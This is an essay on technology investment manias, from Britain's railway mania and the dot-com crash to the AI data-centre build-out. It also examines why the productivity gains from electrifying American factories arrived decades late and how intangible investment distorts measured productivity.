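Customers can wait until a technology has worked for others, but investors who wait that long usually have to pay far more for a share of it, so they buy on expectations. Sometimes so many do this at once that they create an investment mania, a rush of capital into a new technology at prices that later fall sharply. Railways, electric light, radio and the internet all set off manias, while insulin and the laser did not. Researchers disagree about why only some technologies do, and about whether the people who lose money in a mania have made a mistake.

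### A crash without mistakes

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, built a model in which share prices soar and crash even though every investor is rational. Nobody knows how much a new technology will raise productivity, and in the model this uncertainty makes shares in companies using it worth more. If a company's profits are certain to grow by 10% a year, they will be 2.6 times as large after ten years. If growth is equally likely to be 0% or 20% a year, profits will end up either unchanged or 6.2 times as large, which averages 3.6 times.

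Investors pay for this possibility as long as the technology is small, because a failure in one corner of the economy hardly affects their total wealth. Once the whole economy seems likely to adopt it, a disappointment would hurt nearly everything they own at the same time. They then want a higher return for holding the shares, which means a lower price. In the model, uncertainty multiplies the price of a new-technology share by

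exp(½A²σ²) if the economy does not adopt the technology, and

exp(½(1 − 2γ)A²σ²) if it does.

Here σ is the uncertainty about the yearly productivity gain, A grows with the number of years the gain can build up, and γ measures how much investors dislike risk. Pástor and Veronesi set γ at 4. If A is 18 and σ is two percentage points, the multiplier is 1.07 without adoption and 0.64 with it. The price is therefore 40% lower with adoption, even when investors expect almost the same productivity gain in both cases. Good news about the technology raises prices early on, because investors expect higher profits, and lowers them later, because adoption becomes more likely.

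Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 possible histories of a new technology, of which about 2% ended in wide adoption. In those histories, new-technology shares rose and then typically fell for about five years. In the others, the shares had no such peak on average. Investors could not tell beforehand which kind of history they were in, but across all 50,000 they earned, on average, the returns they expected.

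The internet fits this pattern. Between 1997 and 2002 the technology-heavy NASDAQ index became twice as sensitive to movements in the rest of the market, as expected if the risk was spreading to the whole economy. However, Pástor and Veronesi infer the date of wide adoption, 2002, largely from the same market data, so the match shows that the model is consistent with the boom but does little to test it.

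### A crash at the turning point

The economic historian Carlota Perez argues that a crash is a normal stage in a technological revolution. In the installation period, investors seeking high returns pour money into new companies and infrastructure, much of it speculatively, and wealth becomes more unequal. The bubble then collapses and a recession follows. If governments then restrain finance and encourage production, a deployment period begins in which the technology spreads through the economy. Technology Magazine's *What Is Carlota Perez’s Deployment Framework?* (2026) puts the whole sequence at 50 to 60 years.

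One of Perez's examples is Britain's canal mania, which she describes as ending in the panic of 1793, followed by a short recession and then rapid growth in the first decades of the nineteenth century.

Perez's theory is hard to test because its dates can be shifted. *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble* (Perez, 2009) treats the internet crash and the financial crisis later in the decade as two stages of one event, equivalent to the crash of 1929. *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* (Perez, 2012) still places the world at the turning point.

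It is unclear what Perez's theory implies about AI. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) applied it to spending on data centres. But Wladawsky-Berger (2024) quotes Perez as saying that AI belongs to "a larger, more mature technological revolution" that began half a century ago. If so, an AI crash would not be the turning point her theory describes, and the theory gives no particular reason to expect a golden age after it.

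### Why some technologies have no bubble

Five successful revolutions can't show what makes a bubble likely, because they leave out the technologies that never had one. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), therefore began with a list of 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970 and then looked for bubbles among them. They found four conditions that make a bubble more likely:

- Nobody knows which businesses will profit from the technology.
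- The public can buy shares in "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend on that technology.
- A simple story persuades many investors of the same thing.
- Many of the investors are novices.

Radio met all four conditions. In the early 1920s nobody knew whether profits would come from broadcasting, receivers or transmitters, but anyone could hear an opera on the radio and buy shares in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). Goldfarb and Kirsch report that an RCA share cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932.

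The most useful comparison is between Cleveland and London, which had the same electric arc lamps. Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland with them in 1879. Wealthy local businessmen financed his company, ordinary people had almost no way to trade its shares, and no bubble formed. In London, the stock exchange listed small companies and gave buyers up to two weeks to pay. Investors there put about £7 million into electrical companies in the first five months of 1882, and the boom then collapsed.

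Goldfarb and Kirsch then applied their conditions to 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and laparoscopic surgery. They admit that some technologies with favourable conditions never had a bubble. Their method is also somewhat circular, because they call a boom and bust a bubble only if it came with an influx of novices and an identifiable story.

### What would separate the theories

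Pástor and Veronesi think reasonable investors can produce a crash, while Goldfarb and Kirsch think many of the buyers are fooled. Perez agrees that speculation is excessive but thinks it pays for infrastructure the economy later needs.

In the model, rational investors produce a boom and bust mainly when the technology succeeds, so failed technologies are one test of it. Hydrogen fuel cells fit the model poorly. Shares in the Canadian fuel-cell maker Ballard Power Systems soared until 2000 and then lost most of their value, although fuel cells have still not spread widely. The model also does not obviously explain why London had an electric light boom and Cleveland did not.

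*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites earlier research which found that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but does not necessarily lower the average return. An investor who avoided every boom would have missed enough gains to offset the losses avoided. To test Perez's theory, researchers would need to compare countries that had the same crash but regulated finance differently afterwards.

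The best evidence on whether investors were fooled is what they could have known at the time, and historians know a good deal about that for Britain's railways.

### Britain's railway mania

British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, and promoters rushed to Parliament for permission to build new lines. Buyers of new shares usually paid a tenth of the price or less at first. The companies called for the rest in instalments as they built, so someone who had paid £10 might still owe £90. Many of these calls came after prices had started to fall, and some investors had to sell shares to meet them.

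British railway companies spent about £44 million in 1847, close to 7% of national income. The total capital they had raised grew from roughly £65 million at the end of 1843 to £240 million at the end of 1850. By then, railway shares had fallen by about two-thirds from their peak. Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters were among the investors. Goldfarb and Kirsch call the mania several times as large as the dot-com bubble, relative to the size of the economy.

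Andrew Odlyzko, who exposed the false claim about internet traffic, also found that investors in the railway mania had trustworthy figures showing that there would be too little traffic to produce the profits they expected, and that they ignored these figures for years. This is hard to reconcile with purely rational investors. But naive investors may not have been the main cause. The historians Gareth Campbell and John Turner examined who had bought the shares and disputed the popular belief that the buyers were mostly novices.

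The lines remained after the mania. Britain's railways grew from about 2,000 miles at the end of 1843 to about 6,000 in 1850, while passenger journeys rose from under 30 million a year to about 67 million. Many passengers were poor, since a law of 1844 required new lines to run at least one cheap train each weekday at a penny a mile. Crafts reports that British railways returned 15% to society and 5% to investors, as one would expect from a network built this way.

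### The telecom and dot-com boom

The NASDAQ index closed at 1,005 on the day in August 1995 when the browser company Netscape went public. By Goldfarb and Kirsch's figures, it peaked at 5,132 in March 2000 and stood at 1,185 in September 2002. This 77% fall erased $4.4 trillion of market value, and the index did not regain its inflation-adjusted peak until January 2018.

Much of the $4.4 trillion lost on the NASDAQ had never been spent on anything. It existed only as high share prices, and people who sold near the peak kept what later buyers lost. Less money went into physical assets, but the sums were still large. In the five years after a 1996 law opened American telecoms to more competition, companies put more than $500 billion, much of it borrowed, into fibre, switches and wireless networks. The telecoms sector lost roughly $2 trillion in market value, which partly overlaps with the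 NASDAQ loss.

Investors can be right about a technology and still lose everything, as they did with the online shop eToys. In February 2000 they valued it at $7.7 billion, 35% more than the toy chain Toys "R" Us, which took in as much in a day as eToys had in all of 1999. eToys closed in March 2001, long before online shopping and heavy debts contributed to the bankruptcy of Toys "R" Us in 2017.

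Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% by 2000.

Fibre-optic networks remained usable after companies that had built them went bankrupt. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and the Pacific, filed for bankruptcy in 2002 with about $12 billion of debt, and a Singaporean company then bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. Buyers who paid so little for networks could charge much less for using them. In the mid-2000s Google was buying unused fibre, and households that had once used slow modems were starting to watch video online.

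### Why users gain when investors lose

Suppose a network costs 100 to build. Its owners plan to charge customers 11 a year, with 1 for running costs and 10 for investors. Several rivals build along the same route and the price collapses. The owners go bankrupt and sell the network for 20. The new owner needs only 2 a year to earn the same rate of return, so it can charge 3.

The original investors have lost 80, and customers pay 8 a year less than planned. Most of that saving is income the investors had hoped to receive. The additional gain comes from people who use the network at a price of 3 but would not at 11. If nobody wants the network even at 3, no one gains from the investors' loss.

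Even without a crash, innovators keep little of the value they create. In a 2004 working paper, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the American economy kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He estimated that their share starts at about 7% and that their extra profits shrink by about 20% a year as competitors copy the innovations. At those rates, an innovation that saves society $100 a year would earn the innovator $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and about $35 over twenty years, out of $2,000 in total savings.

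A revised version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005), adds estimates for major industries and reaches the same conclusion. An alchemist who could turn lead into gold cheaply would not stay rich, because gold would soon be cheap. Nordhaus's figure is an average inferred from profits across the economy, and a few companies with lasting monopolies have kept much more.

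Investors usually receive only a small part of the value a technology creates, so they lose money if they pay for a large part of it. A crash shows that they expected too much profit, which may have nothing to do with how useful the technology is. Railway journeys more than doubled while railway shares lost two-thirds of their value, so use is a better guide to a technology's usefulness than share prices are. If use falls along with share prices, the crash may also reflect a problem with the technology.

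### The AI build-out

According to Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which would, for the first time, be more than the cash their businesses generate. Wachter and Wachter (2026) warn in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the largest technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow as fast as their spending.

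Technology companies increasingly let others own their data centres. A separate entity borrows money to build a data centre and leases it to a technology company, whose rent repays the lenders. At Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns the rest. Meta's lease initially runs for only four years, while the debt runs for more than twenty, so Meta has guaranteed part of the campus's value in case it leaves. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that such arrangements shift the risk rather than remove it, and make it harder to see who would lose money if demand for AI fell short.

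Most of the large spenders are not pure plays in Goldfarb and Kirsch's sense, since they also earn money from advertising, software and shopping. Wang and Chen conclude that bubble-like prices are concentrated in areas such as privately owned model developers, AI applications with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects, and that the big suppliers are better supported by revenue. However, the $75.2 billion in revenue that the chipmaker Nvidia earned from data centres in one recent quarter came largely from other companies' spending on the build-out, and it would shrink if they stopped building.

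### What the build-out adds to GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) counts a data centre when somebody builds it, whether or not anybody ever uses it. Imports are subtracted, because other countries produced them:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $75 million on imported equipment, investment rises by $100 million and imports by $75 million, so GDP rises by $25 million at first.

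Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate the AI boom's total effect on GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Assuming that three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports, he estimated that the build-out had raised the level of GDP by only about 0.3%. The accompanying stock market boom made shareholders richer and more willing to spend, and the two together had raised GDP by about 0.6%.

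Some of the new spending may have displaced other investment. Other private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and extra demand raises interest rates, which discourages projects such as housing.

The build-out does not itself make an accountant or a nurse produce more per hour. Their productivity can rise only if they use the services that the data centres run, and use them well. Furman left such gains out of his estimate, and he calls the signs of them so far "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also finds small effects on national productivity so far. Growth that comes from the build-out is therefore not evidence that AI is making its users more productive, and a fall in GDP when building stops would not show that AI had failed to do so.

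In Furman's simulation, an end to the boom and the loss of the stock market gains would cut growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which would fall well short of a recession. But Furman cautions in *What If?* that the Fed's model tends to produce small responses and represents the financial system poorly. This is a serious limitation because so much of the build-out is now funded by borrowing.

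### Rails, fibre and chips

Railways and fibre stayed useful after their investors had lost money, as people who are relaxed about an AI crash often point out, but the comparison holds for only part of a data centre. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion, with $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for the power supply.

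Large cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years, whereas a railway embankment can last a century and unused buried fibre can stay usable for decades. If a year's $800 billion all went on campuses of this kind, about two-thirds would buy equipment that lasts six years, and the rest would pay for buildings and power connections that last twenty. The assets would lose about $102 billion in value every year, before the owners had paid for electricity or made any profit. If everything lasted twenty years, the annual loss would be $40 billion.

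Technical progress also made old fibre more useful, because better equipment at each end of a cable multiplied what it could carry, whereas better chips compete with old ones. An owner can keep an old chip running as long as it earns more than its electricity costs. In a slump, users would probably get cheap computing for a few years, but nobody could expect chips stored for a decade to be worth much.

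The sites, grid connections and power plants are the parts of the build-out most like a railway. Even a building may need expensive changes, since many older data centres cannot supply the power and cooling that AI equipment requires. But much of the telecoms money of the 1990s also went on electronics that soon became obsolete, and that boom still left something valuable behind.

Short-lived equipment matters most if companies are slow to change how they work. American factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric power. If firms take a similar time to reorganise around AI, they will have replaced the chips they bought in 2026 several times before they finish.

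## Why benefits come late: the electrification of factories

Electric motors probably began driving machinery in American factories in 1883, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. People who expect a new technology to bring benefits late often cite this case. It is worth studying because engineers of the time described in detail what factory owners did during those forty years and why.

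### From line shafts to individual motors

In a steam-powered factory, one engine usually drove everything. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the iron or steel "line shafts" that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from these to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Belts to other floors passed through holes in the ceiling, which helped fires spread. Every shaft turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. A breakdown could stop a room or the entire factory.

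Many owners began by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor and keeping the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor was unchanged. Small workshops often saved money this way, because small steam engines wasted fuel, while large factories usually found steam cheaper. Keeping the shafts was sensible, since owners knew how to work with them and had to replace only the power source.

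During the 1890s some owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. One department could now stop while the others ran, and a broken shaft stopped only the department it drove. Coal use typically fell by 20–25%. Workshops no longer had to line up with a central shaft, so in 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with workshops in six separate wings, which would have been very hard to power with belts from a central shaft. Walls and floors without belt holes slowed the spread of fire, and many owners paid lower insurance premiums. But within each group, the machines still had to be placed along the shaft.

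Fuel for power made up about 0.5% to 3% of a product's cost, so burning a quarter less coal cut total costs by less than 1%.

Unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor, removed the shafts. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, whereas machines that shared a motor rarely all needed full power at once. An owner who looked only at the cost of power had little reason to choose unit drive.

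The gains came from changes in how factories were built and run. With a motor on each machine, workers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and cranes could travel under a clear ceiling. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafts, and the rooms were brighter and cleaner. A breakdown stopped only one machine, and a factory could expand without rehanging shafts. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

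Suppose materials make up half of a factory's costs, and labour, buildings and machines the other half. If the same workers, buildings and machines produce 20% more, their cost per product falls by a sixth. The total cost per product then falls by about 8%, which is more than ten times the largest fuel saving.

Friction in long shafts had favoured compact buildings with several floors. Without shafts, a factory could spread out on one floor, and materials could move from machine to machine without doubling back. The change was not quite this sharp, because Ford's Highland Park plant, the model for the moving assembly line, used both group and unit drive.

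### The surge of the 1920s

Devine gives these figures for American manufacturing:

| Year | Share of factory power that was electric | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors took over half the work of driving factory machinery, yet output per hour grew by only about 1.2% a year. Each unit of capital produced less than before, partly because owners often added motors to factories without replacing the old equipment. In the ten years after 1919, output per hour rose by 72%.

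TFP shows the same break. David and Wright report that TFP in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth was faster than in the previous decade in 13 of 14 industry groups, all but transport equipment, which had already grown unusually fast in the 1910s. The economist Arnold Harberger distinguished productivity growth that rises evenly, like yeast, from growth that pops up in unconnected places, like mushrooms. David and Wright classify the 1920s as yeast, which suggests that most industries shared the same causes.

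*The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of a 1990 paper by Paul David, links individual motors to about half of the speed-up, or roughly 2.5 percentage points a year. The estimate is based on differences between industries, and industries that installed many motors were probably also building many new factories, so some of the gain may have come from new buildings and machines of every kind. Nobody collected national figures on how factories distributed their power, so researchers have to use the number and size of motors as a stand-in for unit drive.

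The timing also supports the view that how factories used motors mattered more than how much electricity they used. If a new method cuts the cost of a product by 30% and spreads along an S-shaped curve, productivity grows fastest when about 54% of output comes from the new method. At 25%, it is already growing about two-thirds as fast. American factories went from 25% to 53% electric between 1909 and 1919, so on this reasoning their productivity should have been growing at close to its fastest rate, but TFP grew by 0.2% a year. Unit drive became common only after the First World War, and its timing fits the surge in productivity much better.

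In 1909, national figures alone gave good reason to call factory electrification a disappointment. The reports that Crocker collected eighteen years before the surge were more informative. They came from enthusiasts who spoke at engineering meetings, so they probably overstate the typical gain, but a sceptical manufacturer could have visited the factories to check.

### Why it took so long

David and Wright attribute most of the delay to the fact that the old factories still worked. Suppose an existing steam-powered factory makes a product for 100 in wages, materials and fuel. A new electric factory would make it for 85, but the owner would also have to earn 20 per product to pay for the new building and machines. That brings the total to 105, so the owner keeps the old factory. A rival who has to build a factory anyway chooses electricity, because a new steam-powered factory would cost 120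 per product. Electric factories therefore spread mainly where firms were expanding or their old plant had worn out.

Electricity was also expensive or unavailable in many places. In 1909 factories generated their own power for 64% of their motor capacity, and utilities supplied more than half only by 1919. By then steam turbines had made large power stations much cheaper to run. State governments had also largely replaced town governments as regulators of utilities, which made it easier for utilities to raise capital and build regional networks. David reports that the real price of electric power fell by 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, by 6.8% a year over the next decade, and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. At those rates, power in 1920 cost about a fifth of what it had in 1892.

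Cheap power was of limited use to a manufacturer who did not know how to apply it, and few firms had anyone who could plan a factory around unit drive. Some utilities supplied this expertise. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation for free. Sarah Sheridan, who ran its sales department, used engineers to help sell a complete service.

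Finally, users and toolmakers had to invent much of the new system themselves. In 1901 manufacturers still built most machine tools for belts and pulleys, and fitting a motor to one did not always improve it much. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their models for motors. The engineer F. B. Duncan complained that this was not enough and that toolmakers had to redesign the machine and the motor for each other. A 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as only a trend. Nobody could efficiently vary the speed of the cheapest and simplest motors, which ran on alternating current. This mattered less once factories bought specialised machines that did one job at nearly one speed.

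These obstacles reinforced each other. A toolmaker had little reason to redesign a lathe for factories without motors, and an owner had little reason to buy motors for lathes designed for belts.

A new source of power does not always bring such a delay. Manufacturers had earlier switched from water to steam without much change in factory design, because steam engines turned the same kinds of shafts. Owners benefited at once from steam's cost advantage and from the freedom to build away from rivers and run in dry seasons.

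### Wages, investment and other countries

The labour market also changed in the 1920s. More than a million immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted this flow, and laws passed in the early 1920s ended it. Relative to prices, industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers raised their hiring standards and kept workers longer. Many wanted high school graduates, who could learn new routines and carry them out reliably. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of these labour-market changes and electrification, in a decade when firms were also investing heavily in new plant.

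They also suspect that the First World War delayed investment in unit drive, in which case part of the surge was catching up. *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years* finds that manufacturing TFP grew only about half as fast during the Depression as during the surge.

Comparing countries is the best way to separate the effect of electric motors from that of American conditions. In Britain, TFP in manufacturing grew by 0.6% a year from 1873 to 1913 and by 1.9% from 1924 to 1937. Growth was faster after 1929 than before, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones, but productivity growth had risen by little more than one percentage point, compared with about five in the United States. David and Wright think one reason for the smaller rise was training, since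 the old apprenticeships were declining in Britain and nothing had replaced them.

In Japan, total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing grew by 2.2% a year from 1908 to 1920, by 4.3% in the 1920s and by 2.2% from 1930 to 1938, according to the economist Ryoshin Minami. Many small workshops had been unable to afford steam engines, so small electric motors gave them their first chance to mechanise. By 1930 the change to electric power was more complete in Japan than in the United States. However, older estimates by Kazushi Ohkawa and Henry Rosovsky show Japanese manufacturing growing more slowly in the 1920s than in the years before and after.

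David and Wright read these histories as the same process under different conditions. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compared five countries and found no general boost from electrification. The disagreement is partly about what the theory predicts. The evidence is against a version in which electrification has to bring a similar surge everywhere. It fits a weaker version, in which electrification only makes a surge possible where skills, wages and investment are favourable, but that version predicts much less.

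Britain and Japan do show that latecomers can move faster than pioneers, because they can copy a finished system without repeating the pioneers' mistakes.

### Is the dynamo a fair guide to computers?

In 1990 David used this history to argue that it was too early to be disappointed with computers. Computers provided 0.56% of the services American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990, so in the late 1980s they were about as far along as electric power in factories at the start of the century. David and Wright later likened the first personal computers to group drive because large organisations often used them as terminals for existing mainframes, which added equipment without changing how people worked.

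Some critics replied that computers were spreading much faster than motors had. The electric share of factory power took 25 years to rise from about 0.5% to 38%, while computers' share of equipment services made the same rise in about 18. David answers that the computer figures include improvements in quality, while the motor figures measure only horsepower. He prefers to compare computers with the motors that drove machines on the factory floor, whose share grew by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914. The computers' share grew by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997, but his data stopped in 1992 and he extended the trend to 1997, so the match is less impressive than it looks.

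The economist Jack Triplett objected in 1998 that the price of computing power had fallen far faster than the price of electricity ever did. David cites Daniel Sichel's estimate that the price of computer services, which include software, fell by 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993, close to the rate at which the price of power fell after 1902. Triplett thought such estimates understated the fall in computer prices. David replied that newer software used up much of the extra speed of newer processors, so users did not benefit in proportion.

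David's stronger reply is that prices alone do not determine the pace of change, which also depends on how hard it is to change everything around the new technology. The history of factories supports him, since the obstacles to electrification went well beyond the price of power. But the same argument makes his numerical matches less relevant.

In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) doubts that there was much delay to explain. He compares computers with steam and electricity at similar stages and finds that computers were already making a relatively large contribution to growth before 1995. He is more puzzled that economists expected more from them so soon.

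David warned against basing forecasts on the dynamo. He wrote that statistical resemblances between two episodes are more likely to be coincidences than signs of a shared cause, and that the history of electricity does not guarantee a surge in productivity from computers.

American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, as David had thought it might. But it slowed again after about ten years, whereas David and Wright describe the 1920s as the start of a period of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. They had hoped that networked hand-held devices would bring the next broad surge, but smartphones spread during the slowdown. Smartphones may have brought benefits that the statistics missed, but the parallel with unit drive has not held so far.

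### Are the delays getting shorter?

Edquist and Henrekson (2006), in *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth*, find a long lag between invention and faster productivity growth for steam, electricity and computers alike. Whether the lag is shrinking depends on where the count begins. Electricity took 52 years from the practical dynamo of 1867 to the start of the American productivity surge in 1919, and computers took 50 years from the ENIAC of 1945 to the pick-up of 1995. Counting from first commercial use, electricity took 37 years and computers took 44. Computers look much quicker only if the count begins with the microprocessor in 1971, which gives 24 years. Three technologies are also too few to establish a trend.

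Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and that the delay was shorter for newer technologies. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they start using a technology, but falling further behind in how intensively they use it.

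These studies measure when a technology arrives and how widely it spreads, not when it brings benefits. American factories had electric motors in the 1880s, and the longest part of the delay came afterwards. Faster arrival shortens the total delay only if firms also reorganise faster.

Software's benefits may arrive sooner than those of factory electrification, because a firm can change a program without waiting for a building to wear out. Old equipment that still works should therefore be less of an obstacle, although old computer systems can be nearly as hard to replace. It is less clear that people now learn new skills or reorganise work any faster than the engineers and toolmakers of 1904 did.

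## Investment that the statistics miss

The engineers and toolmakers who rebuilt American factories around electric motors spent years on designs, layouts and training. National accounts record their wages as a cost but mostly leave out the knowledge they produced. Economists call such assets intangible because they have no physical form. Official figures count a few of them as investment, including software in the American accounts since 1999. They generally leave out staff training, reorganisation and data cleaning, though a firm may spend far more on these than on the software.

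*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) shows how this omission distorts measured productivity. While firms are building the uncounted assets, statisticians count the labour and capital used but not the assets produced, so measured TFP falls below true TFP. Once the assets are in use, statisticians count the goods they help produce but not the assets as inputs, so measured TFP rises above true TFP. A graph of the error over time dips and then rises in a J shape.

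### The dip and the overshoot

Suppose an economy uses 100 units of labour and ordinary capital every year, and its true TFP never changes. At first all 100 units make goods for sale. Firms then adopt a new technology and use some of the units to redesign their work around it. The new processes do not wear out, and each year they add output worth 20% of their cost.

| Year | Effort spent on new processes | Processes already in use | True output | Measured output | True TFP |
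|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 101 | 91 | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 15 | 103 | 93 | 100 |
| 4 | 5 | 25 | 105 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 30 | 106 | 106 | 100 |

Measured inputs stay at 100, so measured TFP equals measured output. In year 2, 90 units make goods and the processes from year 1 add 1, which gives 91. By year 5 measured TFP has reached 106. People do have more goods than in year 0, but the extra 6 is a return on the 30 units that firms spent earlier, which the statistics don't count as investment.

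The paper's formula for the error in TFP growth is

gA − gA* = −η × (sK × gK + sL × gL) + (1 − η) × sU × gU + gM

Here gA is measured TFP growth, gA* is true TFP growth, and η is the share of true output that consists of new uncounted assets. Ordinary capital, labour and the stock of uncounted assets grow at rates gK, gL and gU, and earn shares sK, sL and sU of measured output. The measured share of output, 1 − η, grows at rate gM.

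The term with K and L is negative when capital and labour grow, because some of the increase goes into assets that the statistics miss. The term with U is positive because these uncounted assets help produce counted goods. gM is negative while firms shift effort towards uncounted work and positive when they shift back.

In the table, labour and ordinary capital do not grow, so the part with K and L is zero. In year 2 the new processes contribute about 1 point of growth, while the measured share of output shrinks by about 5%, from 95% to 90%. The total is about −4%, which matches the fall in measured TFP from 95 to 91. In year 4 the processes contribute 2 points and the measured share grows by about 5.5%, so measured TFP rises by 7.5%, although true TFP has not changed.

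### Inferring assets from share prices

To apply the idea to real data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues assumed that uncounted assets grow at the same rate as ordinary capital. The formula then simplifies to

gA* = (1 − η) × gA + η × (gI − gK)

where gI is the growth rate of investment in uncounted assets. They still needed to know how much of that investment there was, and they looked for it in share prices. If investors price companies correctly, a company's market value reflects everything useful it owns, including assets missing from its books.

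Suppose a company owns $100 million of buildings and equipment and $10 million of computers, and its shares and debt are worth $200 million. On this method, the remaining $90 million is the value of uncounted assets, such as the training and new procedures that make the computers useful. That is nine dollars of uncounted assets for each dollar of computers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues made this comparison using about 268,000 yearly records of listed American companies from 1962 to 2017. Investors valued a dollar of ordinary assets at almost exactly a dollar, but a dollar of past research and development at $2.73, or $1.75 when the calculation also treated overhead spending as an asset.

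The paper lacked similar company records for computers and software, so it relied on a 2002 study by Brynjolfsson and two other colleagues, which found that a dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value. The paper's main estimates used a multiplier of 10, and it also tried lower ones.

The choice of multiplier matters a great deal. Suppose that firms invest 1 in software for every 100 of measured output, that capital grows by 3% a year and that measured TFP grows by 1%. True TFP growth is then:

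| Growth in software investment | With a multiplier of 10 | With a multiplier of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.33% | 1.04% |
| 4% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 0% | 0.67% | 0.96% |

Official figures understate growth when software investment is booming and overstate it when the boom ends. With a multiplier of 2, the error is almost zero in both cases.

### The estimates for the United States

Adjusted for research, hardware and software together, American TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Software accounted for most of the gap. Adjusting for software alone put TFP about 12.4% above the official level at the start of 2017. In the late 1990s, uncounted work related to software may have hidden as much as 1.25 percentage points of TFP growth a year. Hardware added only about 3%. Its J-curve was largely complete, since firms had slowed their hardware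 investment and official figures had begun to overstate growth slightly.

Research and development came with large uncounted assets, but including them made almost no difference to estimated productivity growth. Companies have invested in R&D steadily for decades, so the new assets that statisticians miss roughly offset the unrecorded contribution of the old ones. A technology therefore produces a J-curve only when uncounted investment in it surges.

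For AI the effect was still small. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that American output grew 0.55 percentage points a year more slowly in 2010–17 than in 2000–07, a shortfall worth $107 billion in 2017. Companies had invested an estimated $26–39 billion in AI in 2016, so each of those dollars would have needed to come with $2.70 to $4.10 of uncounted investment to explain the shortfall. They thought this plausible for 2017, but AI spending a few years earlier had been far too small to explain the slower growth then. In a talk, Syverson (2022) made a rough estimate for Australia. If each dollar spent on AI came with five dollars of uncounted investment, true GDP would be about 0.4% higher than the official figure.

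Spending on AI has since grown enormously, but the old multiplier cannot simply be applied to it. A multiplier of 10 on the more than $400 billion that the five big technology companies invested in 2025 would imply over $3.6 trillion of uncounted investment, more than a tenth of American GDP, which is hard to believe. Much of the money buys chips that other companies rent, and those companies have to do the reorganising.

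### Market power, optimism and failed investments

A company that faces little competition earns high profits and has a high share price, so it can be worth more than its books show even without investment in training or new procedures. If market power explained $45 million of the value of the company in the example above, its uncounted assets would be worth $45 million, not $90 million. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, found that American profits had been unusually high since 2004. Those profits could come from market power or from uncounted assets, so the finding does not show how much either contributed.

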